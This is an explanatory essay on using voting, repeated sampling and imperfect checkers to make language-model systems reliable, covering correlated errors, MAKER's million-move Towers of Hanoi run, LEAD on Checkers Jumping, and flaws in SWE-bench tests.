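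Models that judge work instead of producing it have the same problem. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models accepting or rejecting factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions. They assumed that each vote reflects a hidden score, and estimated the correlation between two judges' scores, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical scores). For repeated votes by a single model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one vote. Between models with public parameters from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

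A correlation above zero puts a limit on what voting can achieve. If each judge is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of judges grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With judges who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. A single judge errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of additional judges would remove less than a third of the errors.

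Li and Hai also show that a better voting rule can recover some of the loss. They set the number of approvals required according to how serious a wrong acceptance is compared with a wrong rejection, as in the committees of Sah and Stiglitz. This reduced total errors, weighted by seriousness, by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and by about 16% when they also accounted for the measured correlations.

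### Nine workers and one shared failure

A rare common cause can account for most of a large group's errors. In a simple model, nine workers answer a yes-or-no question. In 2% of cases, something such as a faulty document misleads all nine, and they all answer wrongly. In the other 98%, each worker has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A single worker is therefore wrong in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, of cases.

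When nothing misleads the whole group, five or more of the nine are wrong in only 0.089% of cases. The majority's total error rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00089 = 2.09%

If the workers had the same average error of 11.8% but their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 0.19% of cases. The shared failure makes the majority wrong 11 times as often, even though the correlation between any two workers' errors is only 0.15. The table shows how the difference depends on group size.

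| Workers | Majority error with shared failures | Majority error if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.19% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 0.0001% |

With three workers, the two cases are hard to tell apart in a small test. With 25, the prediction that assumes independence is wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Better workers would not help much either. If each erred only 5% of the time outside the shared failures, a majority of nine would still be wrong in 2.0% of cases. Improving on that requires making the shared failures rarer, for example by giving the workers different sources.

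The model also implies that a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a vote of eight to one. All nine workers are right together in 38% of cases and wrong together in 2%, so about one unanimous verdict in 20 is wrong. A vote of eight to one is almost never wrong, because any disagreement means that the shared failure has not occurred. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) examine this effect in a similar model, where a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases but does not mislead every worker. They ask which verdicts a system should send to a more accurate checker if it can check only about a quarter of them.

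When a shared failure misleads each worker with a probability of 80%, checking the closest votes gives a final error rate of 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for checking verdicts at random. At 90%, however, checking the closest votes gives 10.0%, worse than the 9.4% from random checks. The best rule checks unanimous verdicts first and gives 6.7%. These calculations use hypothetical workers, so a developer would have to measure how real ones behave before choosing a rule.

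### A claim of six sigma

Six Sigma is a manufacturing quality standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim to reach it with cheap language models. Their system splits a job into small actions and gives each action to five model calls, which can use models from different developers. It groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, it adds calls, up to 13. They report an error rate of 5% per action for one cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, and 3.4 per million for the whole system. That is 14,700 times lower, and they report that the system costs 80% less than using expensive models.

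The evidence for this is weak. The paper names three business uses but does not report the number of test cases. According to its appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. For 13 votes with an error rate of 5%, that formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not the stated 3.4, which is the threshold of the standard itself.

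Under the voting rule, the system accepts an answer once 60% of the votes support it, so three votes out of five are enough. Three or more of five independent calls err in 0.116% of cases. If those calls give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without asking for more votes. On a yes-or-no question, one answer always has at least three of the five votes, so the system would never make additional calls. Some of the paper's examples apply a stricter rule than the one it states.

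The largest problem is correlation. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and they provide a formula for its effect. It resembles the model of the nine workers, because it treats the calls as failing together with probability ρ × p and as independent otherwise:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × p

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. For 13 votes, the formula allows a correlation of at most about 0.00005, far lower than anyone has measured between language models. The paper states that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, because an algebra error led it to use the expression for 1 − ρ as the expression for the highest tolerable ρ.

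An error rate of 0.4% would still be useful, since it is less than a tenth of the rate for one cheap model and below the 1% that the paper gives for GPT-4o, its larger model. If the reported error rates and correlation are right, a vote of cheap models could beat the larger one in this setting, though by a factor of two or three instead of thousands. To confirm with 95% confidence the original claim of no more than 3.4 errors per million actions, one would have to check about 880,000 actions and find no errors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar objection to N-version programming in aircraft and other life-critical systems. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

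## Voting on every step: Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a cheap OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, make 1,048,575 moves in the puzzle Towers of Hanoi without an error. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move, repeating the call until enough replies agree and discarding replies that look unreliable. The claim that redundancy can replace further training depends heavily on this result, so it matters how much of the success came from the voting and how much from the puzzle.

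### One move per call

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on such puzzles for *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that accuracy collapsed completely on the harder versions. Cognizant's lab built MAKER, and the company's summary of it, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), puts the collapse on Towers of Hanoi at about eight disks, or 255 moves, for models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

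Each call in MAKER contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a two-part strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. To do so, it only has to look at the other two pegs and move the smaller of their top disks from one to the other. The reply must state the move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next call.

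The only history in each call is the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design because models become less reliable as the text they must take into account grows. Their measurements fit that reasoning. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas the error rate per step rose as the running sums tested by Sinha and colleagues went on.

Splitting the puzzle produces short answers that a program can compare exactly, which makes it possible to vote on every move. Splitting alone does not make the solution reliable, because errors still accumulate over a million moves.

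### A race to a lead of k votes

For each move, MAKER keeps requesting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. An answer is a move and the resulting position, so two replies agree only if both match.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to derive if it has only one rival. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A race that the right answer wins contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, in some order, and that order has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now swap every vote in it. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The race that ends correctly is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Those are therefore the odds of a correct decision, and the chance of one is

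step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one has lost everything. The chance of completing a task of s steps without an error is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power s.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. When wrong decisions are rare, reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes. The table applies both formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.998, an error rate of two in 1,000. This is the right order of magnitude for gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate on short replies was around one in 1,000.

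| Required lead k | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no error | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,097 | about 10^−912 | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5% | 2.11 million |
| 3 | 0.008 | 99.2% | 3.16 million |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% | 4.21 million |

Going from a lead of two to a lead of three raises the cost by half and turns a nearly hopeless task into a nearly certain one. Longer tasks need surprisingly little more. To complete s steps without error with probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

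k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a long task, t^(−1/s) − 1 is close to −ln(t) / s, so k grows with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.998, each extra vote of lead makes the achievable task 499 times longer. For a 95% chance of success, ten disks need a lead of two, 20 disks a lead of three, and 30 disks, which take more than a billion moves, a lead of four. The total number of calls is the number of steps times the votes per step, so it grows in proportion to s ln s. Replies for the same move can run in parallel, and the waiting time then grows only in proportion to s.

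Less accurate models need many more votes to get the same result. With p = 0.9, the 20-disk puzzle needs a lead of eight votes and about ten votes per move. With p = 0.6, it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move. If p is 0.5 or lower, no lead is large enough.

### Why large pieces are expensive

Voting on larger pieces works less well, because long answers rarely match. If each call has to produce m moves, all of them are right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that this answer again has one serious rival, which contains a single mistake and has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The ratio between the two is still p to 1 − p, so a lead of k votes is as trustworthy as before. But the other replies contain other mistakes and support neither answer. Only a share p^(m−1) of all replies counts in the race, which multiplies the cost per move by

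1 / p^(m−1)

With p = 0.998, the factor is 1.02 for ten moves per call, 1.2 for 100, 7.4 for 1,000 and about 490 million for 10,000. The cost rises steeply once a piece is longer than the typical distance between two errors, which is 500 moves at this accuracy. By this formula alone, a model as good as gpt-4.1-mini does not need to be limited to one move per call. A weaker model needs shorter pieces. With p = 0.9, the factor is already 2.6 for ten moves and about 34,000 for 100.

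The formula favours large pieces in two ways. It assumes that the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, although a long piece can go wrong at any of its moves. It also assumes that p stays constant, although accuracy probably falls as replies get longer.

### Discarding confused replies

MAKER rejects a reply without counting it if it is longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or does not follow the required format. The format check includes confirming that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once in the new position. Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted answers, which other developers usually try to repair, because they found that a model that gets the format wrong has often gone wrong earlier in its reasoning.

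A reply from move 539,011 shows this kind of confusion. The model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it, so it found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It rechecked the pegs, wrote that "maybe the stacks are not as we think", and kept repeating its reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas a straightforward reply took about 250.

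Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as short ones, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The filter did more to reduce repeated errors on the same move. If all moves were equally difficult and errors independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty ones, and fell when it discarded both. The filter adds few calls. If a share v of replies passes, the system needs 1 / v times as many.

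### Which model is cheapest?

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on random moves. They could do this cheaply because the strategy determines the right answer for every position. They then used each model's error rate, price and reply length to project the cost of a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest error rate. The open models ranged from 3 billion parameters to the trillion of Kimi-K2, and one of them, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost overall. Meyerson and colleagues still used gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because the service hosting gpt-oss-20B was less dependable.

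Accuracy counted for so little because it saves few votes. Under the formulas, a model that never erred would need one vote per move, while gpt-4.1-mini needs three, so perfect accuracy justifies paying at most three times gpt-4.1-mini's price per call. Kimi-K2 cost 15 times as much per output token as gpt-oss-20B, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the more expensive reasoning models would cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if they made no errors.

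This gives limited support for using cheap models as components. The costs are projections, and only gpt-4.1-mini went on to complete the puzzle. All the models also had to work one move at a time, which removes most of the advantages a stronger model could have, such as handling longer sequences of moves reliably or finding a quicker method.

### The test for coinciding errors

The projections hold only if a second reply is likely to be right where the first was wrong. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times.

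The test was too small to show whether errors tend to recur on the same moves. At an error rate of 0.2%, each run would contain about 20 wrong moves. If one in ten of those errors recurred, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no overlap. Yet at that rate, the first two votes would both be wrong on about 200 moves in the full puzzle. The full run had more double errors than chance would produce, which confirms that some moves were harder than others.

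Most moves were still easy. The number left undecided fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so those rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. A simpler rule, in which the first answer to reach three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle without error.

Move 10,241 was the worst case and took 18 rounds. The left peg had disk 1 on top, the middle peg held only disk 13, and the right peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The correct move puts disk 2 on disk 13. In many replies, the model instead read the list of disks on the right peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these replies put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end. MAKER counted these as two different answers, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer eventually pulled ahead, and it kept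 gaining when Meyerson and colleagues drew more replies. But they found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest, and they acknowledge that a single such move can ruin a long task.

The wrong move was also illegal, since it put a larger disk on a smaller one. A few lines of code would have caught it, but MAKER's filter checks only the length and format of a reply.

### What the puzzle made easy

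Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so it never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. They say they did this to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to devise one, and they note that the models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one. The design is fair for an experiment on execution, but it limits the conclusion. Cognizant's own summary describes MAKER as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan".

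Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counts as a step. This takes no effort in Towers of Hanoi, but it is a large part of most real work. They treat finding a good division as a separate open problem and report a first attempt at it. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging, although multiplication, like Towers of Hanoi, has a standard method that divides neatly into small steps. They say the central question is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or for which finding the division would take too much computation.

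A more basic objection is that nobody needs a million model calls to solve this puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) cites a reply to the Apple study in which Opus and Lawsen reported that the models that failed to write out the moves could write a Python function that produces all of them. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program would work, but answer that they are using the puzzle as a convenient way to study whether a system of models can stay accurate over a very long task, not for its solution.

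The answer is reasonable for a study of error correction, but it doesn't support the claim that voting can replace better models. One call that writes a program to solve the puzzle costs far less than three million calls that vote on its moves. The small model could probably write that program too, in which case the puzzle is weak evidence about model size. MAKER would be most useful for long tasks whose steps are simple for a language model but hard to program, such as reading a million letters and sorting them by what the sender wants. Steps like that probably vary in difficulty much more than the moves of Towers of Hanoi.

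### A few steps that the model usually gets wrong

Meyerson and colleagues state the main condition for their method informally. At every step, the right answer must be reasonably likely, and no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. Pushkin and Abbe found that another simple puzzle from the Apple study does not meet this condition.

In Checkers Jumping, a row of cells has n red pieces on the left and n blue pieces on the right, with one empty cell between them. A piece may slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. The aim is to swap the two colours, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 143 for 11 pieces a side and 195 for 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a strategy that always works, and each reply had to give the move and the resulting board.

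Pushkin and Abbe's experiments support the first half of MAKER's design. They compared three arrangements on both puzzles: the model wrote the whole solution in one reply, wrote as many moves as it could before a fresh call continued from the latest position, or made one move per call. One move per call worked best by a wide margin for all the models they tested. The second arrangement also kept the text short, so the gain must come from isolating each step and not only from avoiding long inputs.

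Voting, however, did not let models solve much larger Checkers Jumping puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed beyond 11 pieces a side, regardless of the number of votes. To find out why, Pushkin and Abbe had the model repeat each step 25 times on Towers of Hanoi and 50 times on Checkers Jumping. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate was below 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it was near zero at most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it exceeded 50% at a few. The newer GPT-5.2 had similar peaks with 15 pieces a side.

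At these steps the model usually picked the right move but then wrote down the wrong board. In a long row of identical red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Earlier research had found that language models have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. This problem doesn't arise in Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbe confirmed the cause by testing move choice and board updating separately, with 32 votes each. Accuracy on whole steps was close to accuracy on updating the board alone.

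The voting formula shows how much damage one such step can do. Take a game with 12 pieces a side, which has 168 moves, and suppose that the model is perfect on 167 of them but right only 40% of the time on the last. If its wrong answers at that step are all the same, then:

- a single reply gets it right 40% of the time
- a race to a lead of three gets it right 23% of the time
- a race to a lead of ten gets it right 1.7% of the time

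When the model's most common answer is a wrong board, more votes make that board more likely to win. Average accuracy hides this problem, because the model is right on 99.6% of moves overall. If it were that accurate on every move, voting until one answer led by three votes would finish the game without error 99.999% of the time. The figure is instead 23%, entirely because of how the errors are distributed across moves. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs.

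The comparison is limited because Pushkin and Abbe's baseline uses MAKER's voting rule but not its check, which discards replies with a missing or duplicated disk. A similar check could count the pieces and reject any board with one too many or too few, which is the most common error at the hard steps. A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise miscounts would then need about two and a half times as many calls at those steps, but nearly all the remaining votes would be right. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the pieces or the cells, but leave this for later work. Neither fix would help at a hard step where the wrong answer looks as well-formed as the right one.

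### Starting a few steps earlier

Pushkin and Abbe's remedy, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), is to have the model approach a hard step from an earlier position. At each step, the system first asks the model for several one-step replies, in most tests as many as there are pieces on each side. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. Otherwise, it asks the model to play several moves ahead, starting from the current board and from the boards one or two moves back.

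Each of these sequences includes the current step, so it implies an answer for that step. The system discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and counts the answer from each remaining sequence as one vote. Voting continues until one answer leads by a fixed margin. In the tests with o4-mini and GPT-5.2 summarised in the table below, the sequences were eight moves long and the margin was three votes.

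In Checkers Jumping with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started from the board at that step. It got the same step right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and played forward, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The difficulty seems to lie more in the particular board the model has to read than in the move itself. Votes on the same step from different starting points therefore share fewer errors, even though they all come from one model.

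The table gives the share of games completed without error when the system used three starting points, and when Pushkin and Abbe removed one part of the method.

| Version | o4-mini, 11 a side | o4-mini, 12 a side | o4-mini, 13 a side | GPT-5.2, 15 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96% | 56% | 84% | 100% |
| Sequences stop at the current step | 100% | 36% | 24% | 100% |
| Contradictory sequences also count | 96% | 52% | 80% | 92% |
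| Current board as the only starting point | 96% | 4% | 0% | 60% |

The earlier starting points make the largest difference. Without them, o4-mini almost never finished a game with 12 or 13 pieces a side. The full method completed only 56% of games with 12, a smaller share than with 13, so success depends on which hard steps come up as well as on the length of the game.

The repair uses far more tokens than ordinary voting. In a 195-move game with 13 pieces a side, one call per move used about 460,000 tokens, ordinary voting used 1.5 million, and LEAD used 7 million. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's opening replies often agreed unanimously on a wrong answer, so the lookahead never started. Pushkin and Abbe had to draw 70 opening votes from a pool of replies to make disagreement more likely, which raised token use to 43.5 million per game, 21 times as much as ordinary voting.

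Switching from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 also postponed the failure without removing it. GPT-5.2 completed every game with 13 pieces a side under LEAD, using fewer tokens than o4-mini used to complete 84% of them. GPT-5.2 had hard steps of its own, but only in longer games.

The hard steps also differ between models. A vote among several models might be right on a step that one of them usually gets wrong, if the others usually get it right or at least make different mistakes.

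### What unlimited votes would give

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, study what happens to voting as the number of votes grows without end. Suppose a model can give a finite number of different answers to a question, and one of them is more likely than any other. They prove that a system that keeps sampling will eventually settle on that answer with probability 1, whether or not it is correct. With unlimited votes, a model's accuracy on a set of questions is therefore the share of questions on which its most likely answer is correct.

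Voting has a stricter limit on a chain of steps, because the right answer must be the most common one at every step. When it is, enough votes will bring the chance of completing the whole task as close to 100% as desired. But a single step where a wrong answer is more common makes the task almost certain to fail once there are enough votes. The right answer was the most common at every step for gpt-4.1-mini on Towers of Hanoi. For o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, this stopped being true at 12 pieces a side.

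To measure how far the limit is from ordinary performance, Komiyama and colleagues had 11 open models answer each of the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school pupils, at least 80 times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was right 74.4% of the time with a single answer and 85.4% with a vote of five, and its limit was 90%, or 27 of the 30 questions. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was right 64.3% of the time with a single answer, and its limit was 83.3%.

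These gains are larger than they could be if the right answer needed more than half the votes. On one question gpt-oss-20B was right only 20% of the time, but its wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was still the most common. Such questions need many votes. The number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in frequency between the two most common answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes. Komiyama and colleagues avoid many of these votes by stopping as soon as the leading answer is clear. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, their method used an average of three votes to match the accuracy of a fixed ten.

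Voting also let a less accurate model catch up with a better one that answered only once. Five votes from gpt-oss-20B were about as accurate as one answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which scored 85.8%. With five votes of its own, the Qwen model reached 88.8%. With unlimited votes, both would score 90% (27 of 30 questions), but a test this small provides little evidence about which model is better.

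Mixing models can raise the limit. A vote with 70% of the weight on gpt-oss-20B and 30% on Phi-4-reasoning had a limit of 93.3%, one more question right than gpt-oss-20B alone, because Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer to that question was correct. This supports combining models with different hard steps, but someone has to choose the weights without knowing the answers. When Komiyama and colleagues chose weights on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one, mixtures of three models did at least as well as their best member in 64% of cases.

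Mixing these two models cannot help on question 15, because gpt-oss-20B never gave the right answer, 735, in 85 attempts, and Phi-4-reasoning never gave it in 160. Both most often answered 147. On question 14, gpt-oss-20B found the right answer in three of its 85 attempts. A vote would almost never select an answer that rare, but a system that could recognise it would find it in about 30 attempts on average.

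## Many attempts and one checker

In repeated sampling, a model keeps answering until a verifier accepts an answer. This can find right answers that are too rare to win a vote. If each attempt is right with probability p and the verifier never errs, the model needs 1/p attempts on average.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how far this approach can go. They separate two things a system needs, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, which equals pass@k averaged over a benchmark. Precision is how often the system picks out a right attempt when it has one.

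### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem for sets of maths and programming problems. Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on maths problems.

Some of the gain in maths may be luck, because the checker tested only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses will match many answers that are short numbers. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to easier school problems, and found more than 90% of it sound. That is reassuring about the larger model but is weak evidence about Pythia. On the contest problems, where guessing doesn't work, all the Pythia models scored zero even after 10,000 attempts, because repeated sampling can only amplify an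 ability that a model already has.

For many models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed the curve

c = exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Coverage rises quickly at first, and each further gain then takes a multiple of the attempts so far. The curve is only a description, and some results, such as those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs, did not follow it closely.

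### A cheap model with 250 attempts

The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues, mostly bug reports, from public Python projects. The model gets an issue and the project's code, and edits the code to resolve the issue. The edit passes if the project's tests succeed, including tests, never shown to the model, for the human programmer's fix.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model with open parameters, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt system, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. If every issue had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, 25 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them, so its failures were heavily concentrated on particular issues. Fitting the curve above to the 15.9% and 56% results gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, which predicts 27% for five attempts, close to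 the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured.

They also compared costs at the prices of 2024, with the same software around each model.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five cheap attempts solved more issues than one expensive attempt, at less than a third of the cost. But the better-known figure is for 250 attempts per issue, which at the same price per attempt would cost $540 in total, more than ten times as much as one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

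A larger problem is that DeepSeek's successful attempts were picked out with the same hidden tests that the benchmark uses for scoring, while the other systems had to submit their only attempt without checking it against those tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) points out that in ordinary work these tests don't exist yet when someone reports a bug. The 56% therefore shows what DeepSeek could do if a developer had already written the tests for the fix. The cost comparison also leaves out the cost of writing those tests.

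Without tests to identify the right answers, most of the benefit disappeared. On the maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers with a majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and with a vote weighted by its scores. The extra 9,900 attempts raised the success rate of these methods by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

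The better choice of model also depended on the task. When Brown and colleagues held total computation equal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on both sets of word problems and on formal proofs. On programming contests, the larger model almost always did better.

### What became of the benchmark

By September 2025, developers had moved from SWE-bench Lite to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human experts had screened for fairness, to measure progress. Lite's best entry then stood at 60.3%, and nobody had added a new entry since June, according to Martinez and Franch. The SWE-bench website still lists Lite as a subset for less costly evaluation.

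Later studies found that the tests in both sets are flawed, and that some accept wrong code. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found that 170 of 599 edits that had passed on SWE-bench Lite were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an issue that requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The test covers only the case where both coordinates have missing values, so a faulty edit by an IBM system passed.

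Estimates of how much these mistakes inflate agents' scores vary widely between studies. *Establishing Best Practices* puts the inflation at only 1.6% on Lite and 2.3% on Verified. But when *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 Verified issues, agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The tests from *UTBoost* had lowered them by 0.7 points. A developer who has found few false acceptances may therefore not have searched hard enough.

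Other tests reject correct code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same edit. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so correct edits that use another name fail. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

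False rejections do more than waste attempts if a test rejects every correct answer that a model is likely to give. The system then keeps trying until it gives up or finds a wrong answer that passes.

### How much an imperfect check is worth

Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt. The checker accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability pβ, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. Among accepted answers, the share that is right is

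r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before × β / α

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of reliable organisations on this rule, which follows directly from Bayes' theorem. A checker's value depends on the ratio β / α. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 19, so when it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 19, whoever produced it.

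The share of accepted answers that are right still depends on the model making the attempts. If the model makes 1,000 attempts and is right 20% of the time, the checker accepts 190 of the 200 right answers and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the same checker accepts 19 of the 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 28% of accepted answers are right.

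Further attempts don't change these percentages. They make the system more likely to return an answer, but every accepted answer has the same chance of being right. A second checker that makes different mistakes would help. If two such checkers err independently of each other, both on right answers and on wrong ones, their ratios multiply, giving 19 × 19 = 361.

| Model right per attempt | Accepted answers right, one checker | Attempts per accepted answer | Accepted answers right, two independent checkers |
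|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.0 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 4.3 | 98.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 14.7 | 88% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 19.3 | 42% |

The last column is optimistic, because checkers, like voters, often make the same mistakes.

The formula also shows how good a checker must be to make up for a weak model. Suppose 99% of the answers a system returns must be right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers. The checker can then accept at most about one in 420 wrong answers if the model is right 20% of the time, and about one in 5,100 if the model is right 2% of the time.

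### Why weak models fall short when tests are incomplete

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and extended versions of both sets add many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to choose among the attempts and the extended tests to check how many of the chosen programs were correct. Brown and colleagues had used the same tests for both choosing and checking, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

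For most models, Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per task on HumanEval, and they drew 50 on MBPP. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs failed the extended tests. This puts a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. Let the strong model make one attempt, with no tests to help it. The weak model cannot match it at any budget if

P(strong model right) > P(weak model right, given that its answer passed)

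Several models fell below this line when Stroebl and colleagues compared them with a single attempt by GPT-4o. The comparison even favoured the weak models, since GPT-4o could also have used the tests.

The wrong programs that passed had ordinary faults. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the odds formula predicts much of the pattern without that explanation. Even if the tests caught the same share of every model's wrong programs, a larger share of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, because it writes fewer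 correct ones.

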